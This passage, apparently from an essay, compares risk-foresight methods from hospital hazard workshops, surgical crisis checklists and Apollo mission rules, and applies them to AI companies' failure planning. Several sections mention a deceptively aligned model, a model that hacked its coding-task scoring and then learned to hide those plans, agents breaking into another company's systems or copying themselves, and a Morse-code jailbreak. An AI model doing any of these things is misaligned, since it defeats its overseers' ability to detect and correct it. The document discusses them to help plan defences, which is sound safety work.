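Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The groups shared no members, but they had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
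| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The groups also disagreed about the most serious risks. The HFMEA group chose some risks to analyse further, and none of the 12 it rated highest among these had a full match on the SWIFT list. Seven of the 12, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. The SWIFT group picked out three risks as especially important, and the HFMEA group had listed only two of them, neither as a high risk.

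Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks both groups had missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch another batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake must contain many more than they have caught. For two lists of risks, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1$$

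where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of risks on both. Here $n_1 = 61$, $n_2 = 72$ and $m$ is about 23 if a partial match counts as half, which gives a total of about 190. Each group would then have found only a third or so of the risks, and the two together about 110, or 58%.

The formula assumes that the groups worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to notice. But some risks are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any risk that neither group could have considered.

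Investigations of past incidents and observation of the service had already identified poor communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a major problem, but it hardly appeared on either list. Neither group mentioned needle safety or possible mismatches between a patient's paper and electronic records. The HFMEA group began to discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure, though one item about explaining a new dose stayed on the list. Potts and colleagues give no counts for this comparison, so the result can't be expressed as a percentage like those from the antibiotic and radiotherapy studies.

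They trace much of the problem to the diagram, which covered only what the service controlled. The worst risks arose when patients moved from one service to another. Similarly, if an AI company maps only its own systems, no step on the map will prompt anyone to ask what happens if an agent breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

Nine of the ten participants nevertheless thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. A team's satisfaction with a premortem is therefore poor evidence that the list of failures it produced is complete.

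The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from the methods, because the groups had different members and one had three times as long. Potts and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Shebl's team in which two groups applied the same method to the same process, and few risks appeared on both lists. This suggests that the results depend heavily on who takes part, so a company might gain as much from adding a second group as from adding a second method.

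### Judging which failures are likely

A team that has listed 72 risks has to decide which to deal with first. In standard FMEA, people score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Shebl and colleagues object that the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

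In the radiotherapy scores, treating the wrong patient got $10 \times 2 \times 2 = 40$, while coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which can enlarge the area treated, got $5 \times 8 \times 10 = 400$. Gilmore and Rowbottom also tried ranking failures by severity first, which moved treating the wrong patient close to the top. An AI company should probably do the same, since multiplying the scores can push a rare catastrophe below a common nuisance.

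People also tend to be too sure of their estimates. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Statements that officials considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

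Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimates and the truth:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

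Before the survey, a random subset of officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the control group (lower is better), but they would have done better by answering 50% every time. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. Such training could make a deployment team less certain that a launch will go well, but it can't help the team identify failures it has missed.

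Officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should have added up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%. A premortem could similarly inflate estimates if people spend half an hour explaining one disaster and then estimate how likely it is. It would be better to estimate the chances of several failures together, along with the chance that none of them happens.

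The officials answered the survey quickly, so their scores reflect intuition more than careful analysis. Professional risk analysts may do better. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, compared 71 contributors to one European country's national risk assessment with 118 master's students. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, meaning they were less prone to test a belief by looking only for evidence that would support it.

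Both groups then had about 40 minutes of training, including a group exercise adapted from NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Their confirmation bias fell, both in general and on questions about risks such as floods and terrorism. This matters for premortems because a team that wants to launch may look mainly for evidence that the model is safe. But there was no untrained comparison group, so the drop may partly reflect taking the test twice. The researchers measured how people test their beliefs, not whether their risk forecasts came true.

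### Structured foresight in AI

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), recommends methods that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to assess risks that have not yet materialised. These methods include scenario analysis, diagrams of causes and consequences, and formal ways of combining experts' judgments. The document describes them as "not yet widely used" in AI risk assessment.

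Even if companies adopt these methods, they may not transfer easily to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led review, points out that engineers developed techniques such as FMEA and SWIFT for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, which general-purpose models lack. The London pharmacists could draw a diagram of their service, but no diagram could cover everything customers might ask an AI agent to do.

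Published catalogues of AI risks can remind a team of dangers it would otherwise overlook. But Ziosi and colleagues also report a warning that such catalogues may seem more complete than they are. A company that uses one as a checklist is especially exposed to this problem, because it may stop looking for other risks once it reaches the end.

An international standard on risk assessment advises organisations to compare the outcomes they predicted with what actually happened, but the review treats this as an open problem for AI. Information about how customers use models is patchy, and the public incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they are skewed towards cases that attract attention rather than those that are most likely or most harmful. A company that checked its premortem against such a database might mainly learn whether it had predicted the failures that were publicised.

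Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give an example FMEA entry for misalignment. The component is the training meant to align the model, and the failure is "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The cause is training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the effect is that the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the probability as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low.

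A team can use an entry like this to look for places where its own training rewards tricking the reviewer. The entry's probability estimate is much less useful. The hospital teams estimated badly even though they could compare their estimates with years of reports, and an AI team has much less to correct its guesses with. In the antibiotic study, the hospital teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year.

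### Lists written by language models

A company might skip the premortem meeting because a language model can list possible failures in seconds. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared the reasons students gave for a plan's failure with an evaluation of the same plan by OpenAI's GPT-4. Their case study was qualitative, and they present the comparison as a first step. GPT-4 is also several generations behind the models companies now use.

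Comparing the two lists can show whether people and models list different failures, but not which list is right. To find that out, researchers would have to check both lists against a historical case or later incidents. If they used a historical case, they would also need to make sure that the model had not learned the outcome from its training data.

If people and models tend to miss different failures, a company should use both, just as the clinic would have gained from combining its two workshops. The team should write its own reasons before seeing the model's list, because people who read the list first may simply agree with it.

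A model's list can't do everything the team's exercise does. In Klein's air-campaign example, a model given only the project plan could perhaps have predicted that the algorithm was too slow, but it would have had no information about the faster one the developers already had. Reading a printout also doesn't give a nervous engineer an easy opportunity to speak up.

A company that asks a new model how it might deceive its developers can trust the answer only as much as it trusts the model, which may be misaligned. Asking a different model, preferably one from another developer, would be safer, although models with similar training may have similar blind spots.

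### Why misalignment is hard to foresee

Ziosi and colleagues note that there is little relevant historical data for estimating the risk of losing control of AI. The record has grown since they wrote in February 2026, but it is still short. If a company had foreseen four of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in the report by Fried and Sabin, its success rate would be 67%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 90%, so the company could be very good at foresight or quite bad at it.

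Waiting for more incidents helps less with AI than in a hospital, where staff may give the same antibiotic in much the same way for years. An AI company may replace a model within months, and the new one may do things the old one couldn't. Even the same model can do more when customers give it better tools or more time. Ziosi and colleagues warn that tests may understate what a model can do if testers give it fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. A premortem based on those results would start from too low an estimate of the model's abilities.

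Some failures are also so odd that a team would be unlikely to list them. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. A team might not have thought of Morse code, but it could have listed the broader possibility that users would disguise requests to get past the safeguards. Broad entries are more likely to cover unexpected failures, but they give engineers fewer specific problems to fix.

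The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when people test it. Training can teach a model to hide what it is doing, whereas a warfarin clinic doesn't change its procedures to get through a hazard analysis. Song and colleagues describe a model that looked for flaws in the scoring of its programming work and wrote "let's hack" as it did so. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it kept cheating but learned to disguise its plans, so anyone reading its reasoning would have found less evidence of cheating.

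One advantage of a premortem is that people can list a failure such as "the model behaved well only in our tests" without any evidence that it happened. They can then ask what they would see if it were true, and plan checks during real use. Companies could start to measure whether teams actually think of such failures. Before each deployment, a company could date and lock its list, then have someone from outside the team compare it with every incident and near miss over the following year. One launch would prove little, but several companies could pool their results without publishing their lists.

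## Experiments on responses written before an emergency

A company that foresees few of its failures can still limit the harm if its staff respond well. Two kinds of experiment test whether deciding on a response in advance helps. Psychologists have studied people who plan their own behaviour, and medical researchers have studied teams that follow a checklist in a crisis.

### If-then plans

In 1993, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer used the term "implementation intention" for a personal plan that ties an action to a situation. For example, someone whose goal is to eat more fruit might plan, "If I am looking for a snack, then I will eat an apple first." A failure plan has the same form, with a trigger as the situation.

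*If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) describes two ways in which such a plan could work. First, the plan makes the situation come to mind more easily, so people notice it sooner and pay attention to it even when this makes them worse at their current task. Second, the plan links the situation to the action in memory, so people start acting with less deliberation.

Both effects would be useful in an emergency, when people have little attention to spare. In *Implementation Intentions*, the design consultant Yu-kai Chou describes a 2001 study in which people had to respond to a cue while doing a demanding second task. Those with an if-then plan responded faster than those with only a goal, and did no worse on the second task.

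*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.65, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 for different types of outcome. According to Chou, the average across all the tests was lower than in 2006, at 0.36, and the 301 tests of behaviour gave the lowest figure, 0.27. One correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results hardly changed the average, but a stricter one reduced it to 0.15.

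These numbers are easier to judge as the chance that a randomly chosen person with a plan does better than a randomly chosen person without one. If results in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, that chance is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it equals 50% when the plan has no effect.

| Estimate | d | Chance that the planner does better |
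|---|---|---|
| 2006, all 94 tests | 0.65 | 68% |
| 2025, all 642 tests | 0.36 | 60% |
| 2025, tests of behaviour only | 0.27 | 58% |
| 2025, all tests, stricter correction | 0.15 | 54% |

Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when plans had an if-then format, when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated. Chou gives the average effect as 0.43 with the if-then format and 0.29 without it, and as 0.45 with rehearsal and 0.33 without it. Each comparison is between different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

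Plans help less when people would have acted anyway. In a 1997 experiment that Chou describes, students completed 62% of their difficult personal projects with an if-then plan and 22% without one, but they completed 84% of easy projects with a plan and 78% without. Measured effects also tend to be larger when people report their own behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of health behaviour in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reports and from 0.14 to 0.37 on objective measures.

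People may also abandon a plan once following it costs them money. Bieleke and colleagues describe three experiments in which 240 students had to pick a matching card as quickly as possible. One correct card appeared before the others, but choosing it had an unpleasant consequence. When the consequence was a burst of noise, students with an if-then plan still chose that card 70% of the time in the last quarter of the experiment, compared with 60% for students with only a goal. When the consequence was losing money, students with a plan chose it 72% of the time in the first quarter but 31% in the last, compared with 39% in the last quarter for students with only a goal.

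Bieleke and colleagues regard this as healthy flexibility, and in a card game it probably is. But following a plan to suspend a profitable model also costs money, and a company needs the plan to hold despite that cost.

A plan's trigger can be fairly broad. In another study in the same review, 133 British office workers planned how to overcome obstacles to exercise. Some planned for specific obstacles, such as a closed gym, and others for the general temptation not to exercise. Two months later, both groups were more active, with no difference between them, while a control group had become less active. But Chou warns that a vague cue such as "if I have some free time" gives no benefit. For an AI company, "an agent behaves worryingly" would also be too vague.

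In most of this research, the person who makes the plan also carries it out. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* cites studies in which such plans also helped groups. But the engineer on duty at a company may never have read its plan, in which case the plan can't help the engineer notice a trigger faster.

### Checklists for a crisis in the operating room

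In 1924 a Philadelphia surgeon, William Wayne Babcock, proposed putting the steps for treating cardiac arrest on a poster in the operating room and drilling the staff on them. The idea hardly spread in medicine for the next 60 years. Cardiac arrest during surgery is now rare enough that a doctor may have little practice treating it, and people forget steps under stress.

The closest test of a written failure plan is a randomised trial that Alex Arriaga and colleagues published in 2013. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which 17 operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals worked through a total of 106 crises in a realistic simulator. The teams included anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, and the crises included cardiac arrest, massive bleeding, severe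 allergic reactions and air in the bloodstream. Each team handled half of its scenarios with a set of crisis checklists within reach and the other half from memory.

Three doctors watched the recordings and scored whether the teams completed 47 key steps from medical guidelines. Teams missed 23% of the steps when working from memory and 6% when using the checklists. After adjustment for factors such as hospital, scenario and fatigue, the risk of missing a step with the checklists was 0.28 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42).

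All 17 teams did better with the checklists. If each team had been equally likely to do better with or without them, the chance of this would be $0.5^{17}$, about 1 in 131,000. The result was this clear in a small trial because the researchers compared each team with itself and staged as many emergencies as they needed. Testing whether premortems prevent serious incidents would take thousands of deployments, but a company could test its response to an incident in a few days of simulation.

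The trial measured whether teams followed the guidelines in a simulator, so it had no patient outcomes. The results are good evidence for the checklists only because doctors already had strong grounds for believing that the recommended steps save lives. The teams also knew they were in a simulation and had the checklists close at hand, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have remembered to look for them on an ordinary working day.

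Some teams started with a list but put it down in the middle of the crisis. Participants asked who should read it aloud, who could call for it, and whether to use it at the first sign of trouble or only when they ran out of ideas. These questions concern decision rights, which the medical steps don't cover.

Gawande and colleagues later helped three hospital organisations introduce the checklists. Six to nine months after two of them, both American, put the checklists in their operating rooms, 83% of the staff who answered a survey knew the checklists were there, but only 17% had been involved in a case where someone used them. Many of the others may not have faced a crisis in that time. Only 19% of staff responded, and people who liked the checklists may have been more likely to answer.

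Writing the plans was useful in itself. The American hospitals discovered missing equipment and faulty procedures when they adapted the lists to their own equipment and emergency numbers. One set up a paging system that called the right people and equipment to the room with a single message. An AI company that writes "return to the previous version of the model" in its failure plan might discover that nobody has ever tried it.

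### The Ontario study

Surgeons also use checklists when nothing has gone wrong. Teams using the World Health Organization's 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist stop to check routine matters before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. In a 2009 study, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced the checklist. Thousands of hospitals adopted it.

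In Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes over three months before and three months after each hospital introduced its checklist. The 101 hospitals performed more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

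Poor uptake could explain the result, even though almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape of Harvard questioned such figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where, after the checklist became mandatory, staff completed it in full for only 39% of operations, and deaths fell only among those patients. That doesn't prove the completed checklist saved them, since staff may have skipped items in the most urgent cases, when patients were already more likely to die.

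A team can also complete a checklist item without changing what it does. Gawande and colleagues tested another routine checklist for operations that drain fluid from the brain. One item was to discuss keeping unnecessary people out of the room because of the risk of infection. The share of teams that had this discussion rose from 6% to 25%, but the number of people in the room stayed the same.

The study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Urbach and colleagues reject this explanation because they had more than 200,000 operations. That was enough to detect a large effect, such as the 43% reduction in deaths that earlier studies together suggested, which would have taken roughly 9,000 operations in each period. But reliably detecting the observed fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% would take about 290,000 in each period. The 95% confidence interval for the odds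 of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the checklists caused the whole fall, they prevented about 64 deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes before each operation.

Alternatively, the checklist may have little effect. The studies that found improvements compared hospitals before and after they adopted it, without a control group, and several combined it with extensive team training. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching, and hospitals with disappointing results were less likely to publish them. Surgical outcomes also tend to improve over time, so even the small fall in Ontario may be unrelated to the checklists.

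The figures rule out an effect in Ontario as large as the one in 2009. They are consistent with either no benefit or a small benefit that careless use reduced, and self-reported compliance can't distinguish the two. A regulator that asks AI companies only whether they have a failure plan would have the same problem, and would learn more from an unannounced drill.

The Ontario result doesn't contradict the crisis-checklist trial. Most patients would survive their operation with or without a routine checklist, so even a good one can rarely prevent a death, whereas a crisis checklist is used when a missed step could be fatal. The trial measured whether teams completed steps in a simulator, while the Ontario study measured deaths in real hospitals. No study of comparable size has measured whether crisis checklists reduce deaths, and their benefit could also be smaller in real hospitals than in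 the simulator.

### Rehearsing the response

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one together. This could provide the rehearsal that seems to make if-then plans more effective. It also lets people notice when two departments each expect the other to act.

Most of the evidence comes from public health, and much of it consists of participants' opinions. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, ran 31 exercises with American health departments and drew their lessons from participants' self-evaluations, evaluation forms and reports written afterwards. In *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, staff from shared residences rated themselves significantly more ready to identify and control an outbreak after the exercise.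 The study didn't measure whether they acted differently when influenza arrived.

These ratings are weak evidence, like the London clinic staff's satisfaction with their hazard workshops. An exercise could leave a team more confident in a plan that doesn't work.

Observers can see problems that participants' ratings miss. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* reports lessons from a real-time exercise in Ireland with more than 200 people, in which communication procedures proved hard to follow. The organisers warned that people easily become confused about their roles during an incident. A company could fix such faults before a real emergency, but the exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show how much fixing them would improve the response.

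Cyber incident response plans are a closer match for AI companies, which also face stolen passwords and compromised systems. Comparing losses at companies with and without such a plan would be misleading, because a company that writes one probably also has better security staff. An AI company could instead adapt the design of the operating-room trial by staging a dozen incidents for its on-call teams and giving each team the written plan for a random half. Outsiders would then score whether the team cut off the agent's access, saved the logs and called the right person in time.

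### Known emergencies and new model behaviour

The operating-room trial is most relevant to AI incidents that, like a cardiac arrest, staff can recognise and already know how to handle. One example is an agent using a stolen password. Each step of the response is simple, but a tired engineer could easily forget one. Mission controllers' flight rules in human spaceflight also settle many decisions about known faults in advance.

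A model that behaves well only in tests is much harder to plan for. No guideline gives a proven fix, so the plan would contain somebody's best guess. A checklist makes people more likely to carry out its steps, whether or not the steps are right. If the plan said "retrain the model to stop the behaviour", a team that had practised it might quickly teach the model to hide the behaviour instead. One developer did this when it trained a model not to write down its plans to cheat.

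The crisis checklists also cover patients whose blood pressure or oxygen level is dangerously low for no known reason. A doctor can support a patient's breathing while looking for the cause. An AI company could similarly write a plan for an agent that is doing something nobody can explain. Before anyone investigated the cause, the engineer on duty would cut the agent's access to tools, save its records and call the person who can order a full stop.

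Such a plan works only if someone notices the behaviour. Monitors in an operating room sound an alarm when a patient's oxygen falls, but an agent secretly copying files may look as if it is doing its job. Cutting off the agent's access also won't help if it has already copied itself to a computer the company doesn't control.

A company also has a financial reason to delay its emergency response, unlike a surgical team treating cardiac arrest. If it suspends a model, it may lose customers, and the alarm may turn out to be false. The students in the card experiment gave up their plans when following them cost money. A company could make it less likely that its own plan is abandoned by letting the engineer on duty suspend the model without asking anyone whose bonus depends on the model, and by promising in advance not to punish a false alarm.

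## The record of contingency planning in spaceflight

Some decisions in spaceflight leave no time for discussion. An Apollo spacecraft descending to the Moon passed a point after which it would touch the ground even at full engine power, and mission controllers in Houston saw everything about three seconds late. NASA therefore made many emergency decisions months before launch and wrote them down as flight rules, which it called mission rules during Apollo. Its records of those flights are detailed enough to compare the plans with what people did when something broke.

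### How a flight rule comes about

Controllers began writing the rules for an Apollo mission six to nine months before launch, according to Kranz and Covington's *Flight Control in the Apollo Program*. The flight director, who led the control team, and his staff set general guidelines. Individual controllers then wrote detailed rules for failures in their own systems, including the instrument readings they would need to decide whether a rule applied. Each rule gave a short description of the malfunction, then the ruling, then any notes. Separate documents recorded the reasoning. The controllers, the crew and management agreed on the final list so nobody would have to negotiate it during the flight.

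One guideline dealt with system failures during the final descent to the Moon. If a system failed in the first five minutes, the crew should abort, because the descent engine still had enough fuel to take them back to orbit. After that, they should usually land in the damaged spacecraft and take off again two hours later. This gave everyone time to study the fault and let the crew return by the procedure they had practised most. It would have been hard to work this out for the first time during the descent.

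Simulations followed, starting two or three months before launch. A simulation supervisor fed invented failures into the control room's displays to test the rules and the people using them. Kranz (1999), in *Oral History 2 Transcript*, recalls that the supervisor also sat in on planning meetings and noted the points on which the flight director and the astronauts couldn't agree, or had settled only because it was late in the day. Those points became training scenarios. An AI company could likewise build scenarios from the disagreements in its own launch meetings, where its staff reveal their doubts about the plan.

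NASA kept revising its mission rules for Apollo 11 in the months before launch. According to the preface to *Flight Mission Rules for Apollo 11* (1969), dated 16 April, the rules would undergo an "extensive evaluation" in simulation, and later revisions would appear on coloured pages. Controllers were still replacing pages on 3 July, less than two weeks before launch, when revision B in NASA's *Apollo 11 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) was dated.

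This preparation could help even when the cause of a problem was unknown. At 36.5 seconds after lift-off, lightning struck Apollo 12 and disconnected all three fuel cells, the spacecraft's main source of electricity. Most of the readings that would have explained the problem disappeared too. The controller John Aaron knew that the spacecraft had a second set of equipment for processing those readings. He asked the crew to switch to it, which would have made sense whatever had caused the power to drop. They did so 98 seconds into the flight, Aaron saw that the fuel cells were disconnected, and the crew had reconnected all three by 171 seconds.

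Kranz and Covington estimate that NASA had discussed, documented and simulated about 80% of the problems on Apollo flights before they occurred. They don't explain how they counted. The figure covers problems "large or small", so it could be high because NASA foresaw many routine faults, even if it foresaw few of the dangerous ones.

### The Apollo 11 alarms

Kranz's team was to control the first lunar landing, and in the last weeks of training it kept failing. The controllers either waited too long and crashed the simulated spacecraft or aborted when they didn't need to. The historian Hersch writes in *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* that on 5 July 1969, eleven days before launch, the supervisor Richard Koos set off a computer alarm with the code 1201. Steve Bales, the controller responsible for guidance, didn't know what it meant and called an abort.

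The team thought it had done everything right, but Koos said Bales should have checked whether the guidance, navigation and thrusters were still working, and considered an abort only if something else was also wrong. Kranz was furious with Koos but told Bales to write rules for the computer alarms, however long it took. Bales phoned late that night to say Koos was right. The next day the team spent four more hours practising with different alarms.

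Bales passed the job of listing the alarms to Jack Garman, a computer specialist who supported him from a back room. In an interview quoted in collectSPACE's *Jack Garman, NASA engineer who 'saved' Apollo 11 from alarms, dies* (2016), Garman describes a handwritten sheet covering every alarm, which they put under the console's glass.

On 20 July, about 33,500 feet above the Moon, Neil Armstrong reported a program alarm with the code 1202. Garman's list showed that the landing could continue if this alarm didn't come back too often. In the transcript in *The First Lunar Landing* (Jones, 1995), Armstrong asks Houston for a reading on the alarm, and eleven seconds later the astronaut Charlie Duke answers from mission control, "We're Go on that alarm." Four more alarms followed during the descent. One had a different code, 1201, but Garman shouted to Bales that it was the same type.

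The answer was right because programmers understood the computer thoroughly. *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (Adler, 1998), written by one of them, explains the codes. The computer had seven small blocks of working memory for the jobs it was running, and five larger ones for jobs that needed more room. A 1202 meant that it had run out of small blocks, and a 1201 meant that it had run out of large ones. Because of a wrong switch setting, the computer kept starting jobs to process data from a radar that the crew didn't need for landing. At each alarm the computer restarted, dropped the radar jobs and resumed steering the engine. The programmers had tested these restarts extensively before the flight.

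Nobody had foreseen the radar problem, and Hersch notes that the simulations had failed to reveal it. The list worked anyway because controllers could use it to decide how to respond to the alarm, whatever the cause. An AI company could likewise decide in advance what to do when an agent loses contact with its monitor, without having to foresee every cause.

The plan had a gap, however. Buzz Aldrin, who was watching the computer beside Armstrong, later said that nobody had told him about the work on alarms. He and Armstrong had to wait for Houston to explain the code over a radio link that had already cut out several times.

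The same controller faced nearly the same alarm twice in 15 days, aborting the first time and continuing the second, which is about as close as spaceflight comes to a before-and-after test. But Bales had also studied for an evening and practiced for four hours, so the change can't all be credited to the written list. The crew's motives had changed too. Armstrong said after the flight that crews in simulations were "spring-loaded" to abort, whereas in the real descent they were spring-loaded to land. The astronauts might therefore have continued without an answer from Houston, although Garman thought they might well have aborted if Bales had told them to.

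### Apollo 13

The plans covered only part of the emergency on Apollo 13. Two days into the flight, in April 1970, an oxygen tank failed and the main spacecraft began to lose its oxygen and electricity. The three astronauts survived by moving into the lunar module, the craft meant to land two of them on the Moon.

NASA could have prevented the Apollo 13 accident. In the weeks before launch, an oxygen tank didn't empty normally after a test, so engineers boiled off the oxygen with the tank's heaters, which took about eight hours. Switches should have turned the heaters off at 80°F, but they failed because they could handle only the spacecraft's 28 volts and the launch site supplied 65. Parts of the heater may have reached 1,000°F, hot enough to ruin the insulation on nearby wires. According to NASA's *Report of Apollo 13 Review Board* (1970), the managers who decided to fly the tank focused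 on the risk of a loose filling tube. Many of them didn't know how long the heaters had been on, and those who did hadn't considered heat damage.

A premortem in that meeting would probably have produced more ideas about the filling tube. To find the real danger, the participants needed to know about both the long heating and the limits of the switches. The board recommended that an expert on the system involved take part in such decisions, and that managers see the full history of any critical part that malfunctions before launch.

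The warning system also failed to alert the controllers. The master alarm didn't sound when the tank's pressure rose too high, because a minor warning about a hydrogen tank was already active and blocked it. A light should have come on in mission control about 30 seconds before the tank failed, but if it did, nobody noticed. The board concluded that a warning at that point couldn't have saved the tank but would have helped controllers understand what had happened. They spent the first minutes suspecting faulty instruments, which the board considered reasonable because one of the tank's gauges had broken hours earlier.

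For several years before Apollo 13, planners had studied using the lunar module as a lifeboat. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, none of these studies had assumed a situation as grave as the one on that flight. Controllers adapted the old studies, and the review board's findings show that they had to add a good deal to them.

| Problem | What NASA had written beforehand | What people worked out during the flight |
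|---|---|---|
| Failing power in the main spacecraft | A checklist for switching off equipment in an emergency | How to recharge the re-entry batteries from the lunar module |
| Starting the lunar module quickly | Three checklists, none of which suited the situation | A shortened version of the normal one, which took less than an hour |
| Supplies meant for two people for two days | A power-saving checklist | Minor changes to the checklist, and new rations for three people for four days |
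| Carbon dioxide in the cabin | A maximum allowable level | A way to fit the main spacecraft's air filters to the lunar module |
| Re-entry with little power | Most of the individual steps | A new sequence, which other astronauts tested in simulators |

Kranz's team began writing the power-saving lists while training for Apollo 9. A simulation supervisor had asked why the team left the lunar module fully powered during a simulated emergency, when it might need the electricity later, and the team had no good answer. Kranz calls the lists the first line of defence on Apollo 13.

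The rules limited carbon dioxide to a pressure of 7.5 millimetres of mercury but included no plan for what to do when it reached that level. The lunar module didn't have enough filters for the trip home, and the main spacecraft's filters didn't fit. Engineers in Houston designed an adapter from a plastic bag, a hose and tape, tested it, and read the instructions to the crew. After the crew built it, the pressure fell from 7.5 to 0.1.

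The Apollo 13 team had time to improvise because the journey home took more than three days. The first version of the re-entry procedure was ready within 12 hours, and the team spent another two days improving it. Improvisation on that scale would have been useless during the Apollo 11 landing. For an AI company, this suggests writing out the steps in full for emergencies that unfold in minutes, such as an agent deleting data. For slower emergencies, it may matter more to have the right experts on call and a copy of the system on which they can test a fix.

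When the Apollo 13 accident happened, lunar module specialists were on duty only because the crew had been due to inspect the module. At another hour, assembling the full team would have taken at least 30 minutes. NASA's review board accepted that nobody can write and rehearse a procedure for every contingency. It asked for a review of the supplies and emergency equipment in both craft, to see whether they could be more useful if a crew again had to use one craft as a lifeboat.

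### Words for a stranded crew

Two days before the first Moon landing, the White House speechwriter William Safire sent President Nixon's aide H. R. Haldeman a statement to use if Armstrong and Aldrin couldn't leave the Moon. The draft begins with the statement that they "will stay on the moon to rest in peace" (Safire, *In the Event of a Moon Disaster*, 1969). Nixon would have given the speech while the two men were still alive (CBS News, *'In Event Of Moon Disaster'*).

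The memo also included a short plan. In a 1999 essay quoted in Mental Floss' *In Event of Moon Disaster*, Safire recalls recommending that the president first telephone each of the "widows-to-be". After NASA cut off contact, a clergyman would follow the procedure for a burial at sea.

Such a draft spares people from having to find words while they are in shock, and it settles who should hear the news first. Its author can also write calmly, without knowing whom the public will blame. General Eisenhower had done something similar before D-Day. But Safire's text couldn't have helped anyone get the astronauts home. It also didn't explain what had gone wrong, because nothing had when he wrote it in July 1969. And it would have been useless if the spacecraft had crashed on landing.

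The draft did not settle the hardest decision, which was when to give up hope. Somebody would have had to declare the men lost, perhaps while engineers were still suggesting ways to start the engine. If the president had spoken too soon, he would have publicly given up on two men whom NASA might still have saved. An AI company with a pre-written statement could make a similar mistake. If the draft says that the company has contained the incident, staff may publish it before checking that this is true.

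### Columbia

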